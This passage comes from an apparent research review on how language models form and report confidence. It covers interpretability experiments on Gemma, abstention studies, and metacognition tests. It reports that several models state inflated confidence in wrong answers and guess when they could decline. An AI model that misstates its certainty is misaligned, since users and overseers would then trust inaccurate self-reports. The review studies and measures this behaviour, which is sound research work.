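| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 | 0.749 | 0.025 | 0.090 |

Agreement between runs can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. If stronger models repeat their errors more consistently, that would explain the pattern, but the figures don't establish it.

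Stated confidence can become less reliable after a model reasons. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated its confidence on logic questions before and after solving them. Its calibration error rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct from incorrect answers, fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

### Models from late 2026

Researchers can't see the token probabilities of many commercial models, so most results on the newest ones compare stated confidence with correctness. These results show that models differ greatly in how they use the confidence scale. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models answered questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. Claude Opus 5.5 stated at least 90% confidence in 1.9% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 45.4% and Gemini 3 Flash in 89.1%. These high-confidence answers were right 100%, 98.9% and 84.9% of the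 time, respectively. Although Opus stated high confidence far less often than Astra, their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78. Gemini 3 Flash had an AUROC of 0.67.

Some recent models still tend to report confidence near the top of the scale. In one part of *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. The same model's confidence averaged only 62 in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of six models. In that study, stated confidence predicted which model had answered far better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

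Forecasts about unsolved problems can be much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate was 61.7%, but the success rate was 10.3%. Selecting problems by the model's own estimates favours problems where it overestimates its chances, so the gap would probably be smaller on problems chosen another way. The model made these estimates before it had an answer, so there was no answer probability to compare them with.

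### Shared causes and noisy readouts

Stated confidence and answer probability could agree without either depending on the other. If each correlates at 0.6 with how easy the question is, and they have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. This is well above the average correlation that Zhang and colleagues found within settings.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out a readout either, because the readout could be noisy. If stated confidence equals the answer probability plus independent random noise, the correlation between the two is 1 / √(1 + k²), where k is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the answer probabilities. The correlation is 0.45 when k is 2. A correlation of 0.135 would require a k of about 7, or less if rounding had already removed some of the information.

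Researchers could test for such noise by sampling the model's stated confidence in the same answer many times and averaging the reports. If independent noise were the only reason the correlation was as low as 0.135, averaging 50 reports per answer would raise it to about 0.69. If the correlation hardly rose, random noise could not be the main explanation, but the reports might still be a readout with a consistent distortion, such as extra confidence on familiar topics.

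## When and where does a language model form the confidence it states?

A weak correlation between stated confidence and answer probability doesn't show where the stated number comes from. Researchers can learn more by changing a model's activations and checking whether its stated confidence changes. In a study for ICML 2026, Kumaran and colleagues did this with several open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers.

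The study examined whether the network computes its confidence on request or stores it beforehand, and whether this confidence reduces to the answer's token probabilities. These questions are independent. For example, a network could store a simple summary of its token probabilities as soon as the answer ends, or it could assess the answer only on request, in a way that the probabilities don't reflect.

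### The positions in the prompt

Gemma first answered thousands of trivia questions in a few words, without reasoning. The researchers then put each question and answer into a new prompt and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. It chose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The new prompt had this order:

question → colon → answer → line break → request for a rating → colon → rating

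| Position | What the network can use there |
|---|---|
| Pre-answer position (the first colon) | The question |
| Answer | The question and the answer so far |
| Post-answer position (the line break) | The question and the whole answer, but not the request |
| Request | The question, the answer and the request so far |
| Rating position (the last colon) | The whole prompt |

In these models, the computation at each position can use earlier positions but not later ones. At the line break, the network has processed the whole answer but not the request for a rating. If the activations there affect the rating, the network must have computed something that the rating uses before it processed the request. The researchers used the token right after the line break as a control, because if any disturbance near the answer changed the rating, disturbing that token should change it too.

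Gemma got 77.4% of the questions right. Its confidence ratings had a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about whether its answers were correct.

### Changing the activations

For the steering experiment, the researchers needed a direction in the activations that corresponds to confidence. They took 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it had rated "No chance", and calculated the average difference in activations between the two groups. All 50 answers were correct, so the direction can't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

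Adding this direction at the post-answer position raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was largest in layers 21–25 at the post-answer position and in layers 30–35 at the rating position. One would expect this order if confidence information forms after the answer and then moves to the position where the model produces its rating. Steering at the control position had no effect.

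Steering alone doesn't establish that the network has stored its confidence. Like stimulating a monkey's visual cortex, steering may only change evidence that a later process uses. For example, the steered direction might represent how familiar an answer seems, and the network might convert that familiarity into confidence only when a prompt asks for it.

In the patching experiment, the researchers took 200 answers to which Gemma had given high confidence ratings and replaced the initial activations of each answer's tokens with averages from other trials. This removed the information about what the answer was, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. The researchers then restored the original activation at a single position in a single layer. Restoring the post-answer position in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring the control position recovered none.

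For instance, if the rating had fallen from 0.90 to 0.05, a recovery of 24% would bring it back to about 0.25. So the post-answer position contains enough information to move the rating, but not enough to reproduce it from any one layer. Restoring the rating position in late layers recovered nearly all of the drop, as expected, since the network computes its output directly from there.

Mean ablation tests whether confidence ratings depend on the activation at a given position when the rest of the network is left intact. The researchers replaced the activation at one position with its average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removes information specific to the current answer. Ablating the post-answer position partly disrupted the ratings, most strongly around layer 25, and so did ablating the rating position after layer 30. Ablating the control position had no effect.

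The swap experiment is the most specific of the four. The researchers took the activation at the post-answer position from one trial and inserted it into another with a different question and answer. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, and the reverse swap raised the rating of a low-confidence one. Any inserted activation might disturb the network, so the researchers also swapped activations between trials with similar confidence. Swaps between high- and low-confidence trials shifted the ratings more than these did, with a peak at layer 26.

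This result makes it unlikely that the line break holds only the content of the answer. If it only encoded that the answer was a river in France, we wouldn't expect the recipient's rating to move towards the donor's. However, the experiment doesn't show that the network has stored a finished rating, because transferring something the rating is based on, such as how well the answer seems to fit the question, would have the same effect.

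Altered activations can also affect a network just because they are unlike anything it normally computes. The researchers checked for this in steering, patching and ablation, and concluded that the alterations stayed within the natural range. That isn't quite true of the stronger steering, which produced activations with a similarity of about 0.992 to the originals, compared with 0.998 or above for 95% of natural pairs. But alterations at the control position were about as large and had no effect on the ratings, so unusual activations are a poor explanation for the results.

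### Tracing the route to the rating

Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones. Researchers can block attention between two positions and see whether the output changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this with a short prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9, blocking attention in 12 neighbouring layers at a time.

| Attention blocked | Ratings that changed, at most |
|---|---|
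| From the rating position to the post-answer position | About 21%, around layers 30–36 |
| From the rating position to the question and answer | About 10% |
| From the rating position to the control position | About 10% |
| From the post-answer position to the answer | About 20%, around layers 22–28 |

From these figures, information appears to move from the answer to the line break, and from there to the rating position. Blocking the rating position's access to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the assessment does not seem to start at the last colon.

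The result was less clear with the longer prompt containing the ten phrases, where blocking attention from the rating position to the post-answer position had no effect. The researchers attribute this to the length of the request, which has more than a hundred tokens that the information can pass through instead. In support of this, 20% of ratings changed when they stopped every later position from using the post-answer position.

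But blocking only the last colon from the question and answer doesn't rule out that the network computes confidence on request. The request's other tokens still have access to the question and answer, so if they can pass information on, the network could also compute confidence there.

Another test with the longer prompt helps estimate how much the later positions contribute. When the researchers stopped all later positions from using the answer, 70% of ratings changed. When they let only the post-answer position use it, 40% changed, so that one position could supply much of what the rating needed. Some of the remaining 40% may reflect general disruption, but some probably reflects information that the network would normally take from the answer after the request begins. The researchers describe storage as the dominant route, but not the only one.

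### Comparing the stored signal with token probabilities

To test whether the stored confidence is a summary of token probabilities, Kumaran and colleagues calculated six measures from the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens: their average, minimum, maximum and variance, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, and activations at the post-answer position explained a further 38%.

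The average log-probability explained 8.4% of the confidence ratings Gemma gave in the later prompt, and only 4.9% of those it gave in the first prompt, where it answered. The probabilities also came from the first prompt, so the change of prompt does not seem to explain the low figure for the later ratings, although *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that such differences can matter a great deal.

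Inconsistent ratings don't explain the gap either. Gemma's two ratings of the same answer correlated at 0.63. Even if all the inconsistency were random noise, correcting for it would raise the share explained by the six measures only from 10% to about 16%.

The comparison is also uneven because the activation at one position has 5,376 numbers, from which a probe can pick up anything that correlates with the ratings, including the topic or a habit of rating certain kinds of answer highly. The 38% figure comes from layer 40, whereas interventions at the post-answer position had their largest effects around layer 25. Some of the information the probe found may therefore play no part in producing the rating, as was the case at the control position.

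More importantly, the 38% is variation in the rating, not in whether the answer is right. The average log-probability predicted correctness slightly better than the ratings did, with an AUROC of 0.75 versus 0.71. The study describes stated confidence as a richer evaluation of the answer than token probabilities, and it may depend on more things, but it was not a better guide to correctness.

Some of those things could be biases. Zhao and colleagues studied two models with 3 billion parameters and found a small set of components that push up the confidence rating at the last position of the prompt. These components responded to the model's answer largely regardless of whether it was right. A bias like this would also count as variation that token probabilities can't explain.

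### The position that produces the answer

If stated confidence were a readout of the signal that produced the answer, then changing that signal should change the rating. Kumaran and colleagues therefore repeated their interventions at the colon before the answer, where the network computes the probabilities of the answer's first token. Steering, patching and ablation all had no effect on the ratings. A probe there explained about 20% of the variation in confidence, compared with about 75% at the post-answer position. (This probe used a different setting from the one in the analysis of token probabilities, so the percentages aren't comparable.)

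The researchers conclude that the model assesses its answer through a separate computation from the one that generates it, but the null result is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The model chooses only the first token of the answer at the colon. It chooses the second at the position of the first, and so on. Much of the signal that produces a multi-token answer is therefore at the answer's own positions. Steering at the last answer token did change the ratings, but this effect is hard to interpret because that position also represents what the answer is.

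Whatever the researchers did to the colon, the later positions could still use the question and the text of the answer. If an intervention at the colon leaves the stated confidence unchanged, that shows only that the model didn't need the information stored there. The confidence could still rest on the same knowledge as the answer, because the network could compute the support for its answer once at the colon and again at the line break.

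The patching test at the colon may not avoid this problem, even though the researchers had made the answer unrecognizable. A meaningless answer deserves a low rating however strongly the network had supported the original one, so a model that used both that support and a check of the visible answer could still give the lowest rating after the researchers restored the colon's activations.

### Other prompts and models

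The post-answer position also affected ratings when Gemma gave a number from 0 to 100, and on two other question sets, one in mathematics and one multiple-choice. On the multiple-choice questions, swaps mainly worked in one direction, raising low ratings. The researchers suggest this is because the model gave mostly high ratings on those questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from another developer, showed the same pattern, but steering had weaker effects.

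Confidence stated in words and confidence stated in numbers may not share a mechanism in other models, despite the success with both in Gemma. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, amplifying 20 internal features linked to uncertainty made the small model Qwen3-4B switch to "I don't know" in 30 of the 82 cases where it had wrongly committed to an answer. The same change corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident numerical ratings.

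Those tests of Gemma and Qwen 2.5 suppressed reasoning, which makes the route from answer to rating easier to trace but makes the tests less like the way people use many current models. The main exception was Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering. Patching and swapping at the post-answer position worked in Magistral too, but mean ablation did not. Probes found more information about confidence as the reasoning progressed, and by its last token they found about as much as at the post-answer position. The network could probably draw on the reasoning when the post-answer position was unavailable.

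In a reasoning model, the position after the answer may be one of many places that contain confidence information. The reasoning model Magistral chose "Almost certain" for about 92% of its answers, which left little variation to explain. It reasoned about the question, but the prompt told it not to reason about the rating. A model that can write out doubts about its answer before giving a rating can base the rating on that text as well as on any stored signal.

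### Can the same signal detect errors?

According to Fleming and Daw's work on people, a first-order readout can't indicate that another answer is more likely than the chosen one. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) used this limit to test whether language models evaluate their answers separately. They had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions and rate its confidence. They then showed it each answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, Gemma gave a second answer.

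Gemma confirmed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught just under a third of its errors. The researchers asked which signals predicted the answers it would flag as wrong. The average log-probability alone had an AUROC of 0.67, and adding stated confidence raised this to 0.83. Among wrong answers, log-probability was uninformative, at 0.48, while stated confidence reached 0.74. (A second calculation in the study gives 0.53 and 0.70.)

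These figures measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, which is often wrong. A rating and a verdict are both the model's judgements about a finished answer, so they may share the same biases. Log-probability was slightly better than stated confidence at predicting whether the first answer was right, by 0.76 to 0.74. The advantage that stated confidence had in predicting Gemma's verdicts also held only partly in Qwen 2.5 7B, where log-probability did better over all answers, by 0.75 to 0.70, although stated confidence was again better among the wrong answers.

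The activations at the line break after the answer predicted Gemma's verdict almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 over all answers and 0.96 among wrong ones. This line break comes before the instruction to check the answer, so the verdict was largely determined before the model processed that instruction. This is good evidence for the claim about timing, whether or not the verdict is correct.

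The post-answer position is sufficient for much of Gemma's error detection but not necessary for it. When the researchers made the answers unrecognizable, Gemma almost lost the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the information at the post-answer position in layer 30 brought back about 74% of that ability. But removing the information at this position alone had no effect in any layer. Removing it along with the information at the last answer token did more damage, which suggests that the two positions hold overlapping copies.

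### Which errors can the model correct?

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on its first answers to 79.2% on its second. It changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the replacements were right. Neither its stated confidence (AUROC 0.52) nor the strength of its verdict (0.53) predicted which replacements would be right. Activations at the post-answer position predicted this modestly (0.61).

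The equivalent figure was 0.68 for Qwen and 0.86 for Gemma on a task that involved classifying the relationship between two sentences. This second task had three labels, so a model that rejected one had only two left. A probe trained to predict successful corrections in one task performed close to chance in the other. Any signal that the model can correct its answer therefore seems to be specific to the task.

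The researchers also showed Gemma wrong answers written by another model. It accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of the unrelated ones. For the same set of questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. A model's own errors are usually ones its knowledge makes plausible, so they should be harder to catch even if it judges every answer by the same standard. The prompt also called the other model's answers "the candidate's", so the experiment can't separate the effect of plausibility from that of who gave the answer.

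*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) looked at this second effect. Models were consistently more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. The difference was largest for a group of wrong answers, where the models' confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer but up to 60% when it appeared to be their own. In a second-order evaluation, making a choice can be legitimate evidence that it is right, but here it seems to have made the models' confidence less accurate.

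### Do these results require a second-order evaluation?

Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system could never conclude that it had made an error. Gemma always picks the most probable token, so its confidence would by definition be highest for the answer it chose. But most trivia questions have more than two possible answers, so the most probable one can still be less than 50% likely, and a first-order system could then report "my answer is probably wrong".

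Picking the most probable token at each step doesn't guarantee the most probable answer. Suppose a question asks for an author, and the first name "William" has a probability of 0.4, split equally between four surnames. "Mary Shelley" has a probability of 0.3. The model starts with "William" and produces a full name with a probability of only 0.1. If it could then compare whole answers using the same probabilities, it would prefer "Mary Shelley" without any new kind of evaluation.

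The improvement in Gemma's second answers is harder to explain this way. About one in six of the answers it flagged as wrong were right, compared with about three in ten of their replacements. If the model had moved to the next most probable answer, the replacements should usually have been less accurate than the originals. However, the first answers had to be short and without reasoning, while the second often contained reasoning, so the model may have found better answers by working through the question. That would be similar to how a person keeps accumulating evidence after a choice, which doesn't require a separate evaluation.

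The decision variable could also be agreement across repeated samples, rather than token probability. The researchers sampled 20 answers to each question and counted how many were correct, which measures whether the model knows the answer. They did not count how many matched the answer the model was judging. A wrong answer that appears in 18 of 20 samples has much stronger support than one that appears in 3, even if no sample is correct in either case. Stated confidence might follow this agreement closely but be only weakly related to the token probabilities of a single run.

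Token probabilities are a better measure of support when there are only two fixed options. In a two-option visual task, where the logit difference behaves much like a decision variable, Kumaran and colleagues used that difference to predict fairly well whether a model would later stand by its answer (AUROC 0.84). They suggest that stated confidence may add a second stage of evaluation to this signal, but they did not measure it in this task. Doing so would be a stronger test than the trivia questions. If a model stated low confidence in a group of answers that the logits favoured but that turned out to be mostly wrong, it would be using information that the logits didn't contain.

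The evidence so far counts against the simplest first-order account of Gemma's ratings, in which the model reads out the token probabilities of its answer. It supports an account in which the network processes the question and answer further once the answer is complete. It doesn't yet show whether this processing is a second-order evaluation that uses partly independent evidence, or a repeated or longer assessment of the same evidence. The difference matters for error detection, because reassessing the same faulty knowledge will often repeat the error.

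### Automatic, but after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues call the model's self-evaluation automatic because it forms before the model processes the request for a rating. In their main experiments, however, the model was processing its earlier answer in a new prompt, which opened with a statement that a question and the model's previous answer would follow. That statement doesn't mention confidence, but it might lead a model to predict that some kind of review is coming.

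The researchers point out that activations depend only on the preceding text, so a model has the same activations whether it writes an answer or finds it in the prompt. This is true if everything before the answer is also the same. In their study, the prompt that produced the answers began with instructions about confidence, and the later prompt did not. The same signal plausibly forms in an ordinary conversation where nobody has mentioned confidence or review, but these experiments don't test that directly.

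The signal is "not post hoc" in the sense that it forms before the model is asked for its confidence, but it forms after the answer is complete. Even a rating that comes entirely from this signal is therefore an assessment of the answer, not a report of how the model arrived at it.

The stated number also depends on processing after the signal is stored. The components that Zhao and colleagues found at the later rating position can raise the rating whatever the quality of the answer. In Gemma, too, most of the lost confidence did not return when the researchers restored only the post-answer position. A model could therefore form a fairly accurate assessment as its answer ends and still state a number that is much too high.

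## Does stated confidence track being right or being willing to stand by the answer?

The assessment a model forms as it finishes its answer could be an estimate of whether the answer is right, or something closer to a readiness to stand by it. The two can differ, just as a person may defend an answer they doubt because admitting ignorance seems worse. To compare the two, researchers let a model withhold its answer, much as monkeys could take a sure reward.

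### Giving models a way out

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The study had four phases:

1. The models answered every question. The researchers recorded the answer probability and, in a separate prompt, asked for a confidence rating in words.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
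3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations while it chose among the five options.
4. They told the models to abstain unless their confidence exceeded a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

Both confidence measures came from the first phase, when abstaining wasn't possible, so they can't be after-effects of a decision to abstain.

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. If it had also got that 30.0% right in the first phase, it had previously answered about 60% of the questions it declined correctly. Abstention was therefore only loosely related to being wrong.

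Answer probability predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than the difficulty of the question, its wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. The researchers had used other questions to rescale the probabilities to match accuracy more closely. On this scale, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77%, and Gemma at 38%.

Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53–0.60 against 0.63–0.75. But in all four models, adding either measure to the other improved the prediction of abstention. For GPT-4o, either measure combined with the control variables gave a fit of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both together gave 0.22. If stated confidence were only a copy of the answer probability with independent random noise, it would have added nothing, so it must share something with the decision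 to abstain that the answer probability lacks.

The models also responded to the thresholds they were given, but rarely as instructed. When GPT-4o's answer probability was 80%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of 46%, rather than the ideal 80%. DeepSeek came closer, at 76%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

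### What the steering changed

The researchers steered Gemma using 50 questions it had answered correctly. On 25 of them, its best answer had a large lead over the abstain option, and on the other 25 the lead was small. They added or subtracted the average difference in activations between the two groups at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses an option. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence.

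The researchers attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The first figure explains less than it seems to, because Gemma always chose the most probable option and so abstained exactly when that was the abstain option. A shift of probability away from abstaining is therefore almost the same thing as a lower rate of abstention.

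The steering direction may contain a general inclination to answer as well as confidence in a particular answer, because the two groups of questions differed in how far the best answer led the abstain option. The experiment shows that activations at this position control abstention, but it doesn't isolate confidence as the cause.

### The conflict over the pre-answer position

Activations at the colon before the answer explained 39% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence and 58% in its answer probability. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues' study of stored confidence, in which altering activations at the same position did not change the later rating.

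The two studies conflict much less if we distinguish reading information from changing it. The study of stored confidence could also read some confidence information at the colon, but its null result was that the rating didn't depend on what the network had computed there. The abstention study never tested whether the rating depended on that computation. It steered at the colon but measured the choice the network makes at that same position, so an effect was much easier to obtain. Its stated confidence came from a separate prompt, where the network had no access to the earlier activations. Those activations could predict the rating only because the same network had processed the same question twice.

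The tasks also differ. In the multiple-choice task, Gemma has already processed all four options when it reaches the colon, so it can assess the one it is about to choose. In the study of stored confidence, the main task required a free-text answer, which didn't exist yet at the colon. A control supports this explanation, because activations at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither confidence measure.

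The two studies are therefore compatible. A confidence signal may be present before the answer when the options are visible, and the rating may still depend on an assessment made afterwards. Altering the activations at the colon in a multiple-choice prompt that then asks for a rating would test this directly.

### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran went on to test whether stated confidence better predicts that an answer is correct or that the model will stand by it. The model answered a question and rated its confidence. In a further prompt, the model saw its answer and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The tests covered both reasoning and non-reasoning models, with questions ranging from simple facts to expert-level problems.

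For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

decision-truth gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The abstention AUROC measures how well confidence separates the answers the model later kept from those it withheld. GPT-4o's numerical ratings on factual questions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.84 for abstention and 0.60 for correctness.

The gap for stated confidence averaged +0.16 across 46 comparisons, with no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The gap for answer probability was about zero across 23 comparisons. Kumaran concludes that answer probability reflects the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence is a readout of the model's readiness to commit to it.

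The separate AUROCs give a different impression from the gaps. These are the averages for the four non-reasoning models on two sets of questions, with ratings given in words:

| | Abstention | Correctness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Answer probability | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

In these models, stated confidence predicted abstention hardly better than answer probability did, so it was not a special measure of willingness to stand by an answer. It was worse at predicting correctness, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between the gaps.

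### Would an honest estimate look any different?

Even if stated confidence perfectly matched the model's internal estimate that its answer is correct, it could still predict whether the model keeps the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. This is because the model itself determines whether it keeps the answer, while correctness depends on facts the model may lack.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 50 with 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. It withholds every answer in the second group. Its stated confidence predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.70. The gap of 0.30 is almost twice the average Kumaran found, even though the model reported its probability of being right honestly and accurately each time.

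Kumaran recognizes this and doesn't treat the gap alone as proof. The size of the gap also depends on how sharply the model switches from keeping answers to withholding them, and on how much its confidence could reveal about correctness. When the non-reasoning models got one of the factual questions wrong, they chose the wrong option most similar to the right one 76–84% of the time. Even a careful assessment would often miss errors like these.

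The prompts may also have contributed. Those for the rating and the decision both began by telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had previously given, whereas the answer probability came from a prompt in which no answer had been chosen yet. Two judgements of the same text in nearly the same setting should agree more closely with each other than with a measurement from a different setting. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* found that the preceding text alone can greatly change how well answer probability performs.

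### Removing the answer probability

Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the answer probability could explain. For example, if answers with a probability of 0.80 receive an average rating of 85, an answer with that probability and a rating of 95 has a residual of +10. Kumaran then tested what the residuals predicted.

For the non-reasoning models' ratings in words, the residuals still helped predict whether the model would abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but were about at chance for predicting whether its answer was right (0.49). When Kumaran did the reverse and removed stated confidence from the answer probability, the remainder predicted both abstention (median 0.63) and correctness (0.69).

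Kumaran reasons that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the residuals would be only noise and should predict neither the choice nor correctness. If it also contained a separate commitment component, the residuals should predict the choice but not correctness, as they did.

The first half of this argument fails if the noise affects the model's estimate before it gives its rating. Suppose the estimate is the sum of real evidence and an equally large random error, both normally distributed, and the model withholds any answer whose estimate falls below the median. The error is unrelated to correctness, so it predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.5. But it helps determine which estimates fall below the median, so it predicts abstention with an AUROC of 0.83. A noisy estimate of correctness alone would therefore leave the same pattern in the residuals. The two accounts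 that Kumaran compares have the same mathematical form and differ only in whether the extra component is called an error or a tendency to commit.

The analysis rules out noise that affects only the rating, such as rounding, as the explanation, because such noise couldn't predict a choice made in a separate prompt. So some component influences both the rating and the choice, isn't captured by the answer probability, and doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. It could equally be a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about correctness, for instance because an answer looks familiar.

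Kumaran emphasises cases where the residual AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to have higher residuals. Some of these reversals are artefacts of the method. When many answers share the same rating, subtracting a multiple of the answer probability ranks them in reverse order of that probability. The clearest case is Gemma 4 31B, which gave a numerical rating of 100 to almost every answer on one benchmark. Its residuals had an AUROC of 0.215 for correctness, close to the 0.20 produced by reversing the answer-probability ranking. The same effect could have lowered the median for ratings in words, since a ten-point scale produces many ties.

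### How much rests on the answer probability?

The residual analysis uses answer probability as a proxy for the model's evidence. This is reasonable for the non-reasoning models because answer probability was the best available predictor of correctness. If the ratings had contained much additional sound evidence, the residuals should have predicted correctness, but they mostly did not.

However, answer probability doesn't necessarily include everything the model treats as evidence. A misleading cue can raise a model's estimate that it is right without raising the probability of its answer, and controlling for answer probability won't remove that cue's effect. Kumaran also controlled for whether each answer was right and, for the factual questions, for question difficulty. These controls have the same limitation, because controlling for whether an answer is right doesn't remove the effect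 of the model's false beliefs about it.

The reasoning models provide weaker evidence on this point. Their stated confidence kept a median of 87% of its power to predict abstention after Kumaran controlled for correctness and answer probability. But the probability of the final answer contains little information after the models have reasoned, so controlling for it changes little. The result is compatible with either a commitment signal or an estimate of correctness based on reasoning that the answer probability doesn't capture.

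Varying the penalty for a wrong answer would separate the two accounts better. Telling a model that errors will be heavily penalized should make it less ready to commit to an answer, but shouldn't change its estimate of being right. If its stated confidence fell, that would be good evidence for Kumaran's interpretation. Neither abstention study collected confidence ratings under different penalties.

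Kumaran did change how cautious the model was when deciding whether to answer. The standard prompt warned that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Removing this warning cut GPT-4o's abstention rate on factual questions from 72% to 35%. The numerical ratings it had given earlier predicted both sets of decisions about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.82. We would expect this if the model compared a graded estimate with a cut-off that the prompt could move.

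### A decision before the question?

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4's activations at the post-answer position, before the prompt that offered the choice to abstain. A probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. All the confidence measures combined had predicted the decision with an AUROC of about 0.82, so the activations contained information about the decision that these measures did not capture. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had processed its answer, reached only 0.68 for the decision and 0.53 for correctness.

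The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 has the same weakness as the decision-truth gap. The network makes the later choice itself, from the same question and answer, so its activations can contain almost everything needed to predict that choice, but not facts the network never learned.

The two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of −0.01. Kumaran takes this as a sign that the network represents commitment separately from correctness, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles. Gemma 4 withheld 14.1% of its right answers and 16.9% of its wrong ones. Its decisions were therefore barely related to correctness on these questions, so there is little reason to expect a probe for one to resemble a probe for the other.

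The answers also fell into two groups along the decision direction. The smaller group contained 15.7% of them, almost the same as the 15.3% that Gemma 4 later withheld. Without the warning in the prompt, the model withheld only 3.3% of its answers to the same questions. The activations at the post-answer position came before either version of the prompt, so they can't have contained a final decision, despite the similar percentages. They may have contained a sharp division between more and less acceptable answers, which the model then used differently depending on the instruction.

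Kumaran used steering to test whether the part of the activations specific to stated confidence affects the choice to abstain. He calculated one direction for stated confidence and another for answer probability, then removed from each what it shared with the other. Pushing Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. Steering along the direction specific to answer probability also changed how often it abstained.

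This is causal evidence that the model uses both signals, and it supports the finding that each predicts abstention independently. It doesn't establish what the signal behind stated confidence represents, because a belief that an answer is wrong should also make a model withhold it. The separation also varies by model. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35–0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, but about 0.80 in Gemma 3, which was too close for Kumaran to separate them meaningfully.

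### Tests that don't ask for a rating

Another approach avoids self-reports and tests whether a model can use knowledge of its own abilities to its advantage. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, ICLR 2026) presents two games designed for this purpose, inspired by research on animals.

In the first, a model tries to get as many questions right as possible, and can either answer each one itself or pass it to a teammate. It does best by keeping the questions it is likely to get right. In the second, the model is told that an earlier answer it gave, which it can't see, was wrong, and it has to try again. To avoid repeating the mistake, it needs to work out what it would have answered.

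Ackerman found increasingly strong evidence of both abilities in leading models released since early 2024. The abilities were limited in precision, depended on the context, and varied between models of similar capability. Token probabilities also suggested that the models had an internal signal they could have been using.

These games complement the abstention studies because their score depends on being right. A model that kept answers only out of boldness would lose points when its teammate was better. The results suggest that models' choices reflect some knowledge of whether they will be correct, not just a disposition to answer. Kumaran's data also support this. Every model abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones on every set of questions, although the difference was sometimes less than five percentage points.

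### Some models would rather guess

Two models that judge their answers equally well may still differ in how sure they need to be before answering. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, the firm calculates the share where the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined, and calls this the hallucination rate.

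In October and November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported rates for leading models that ranged from 4% to 59%.

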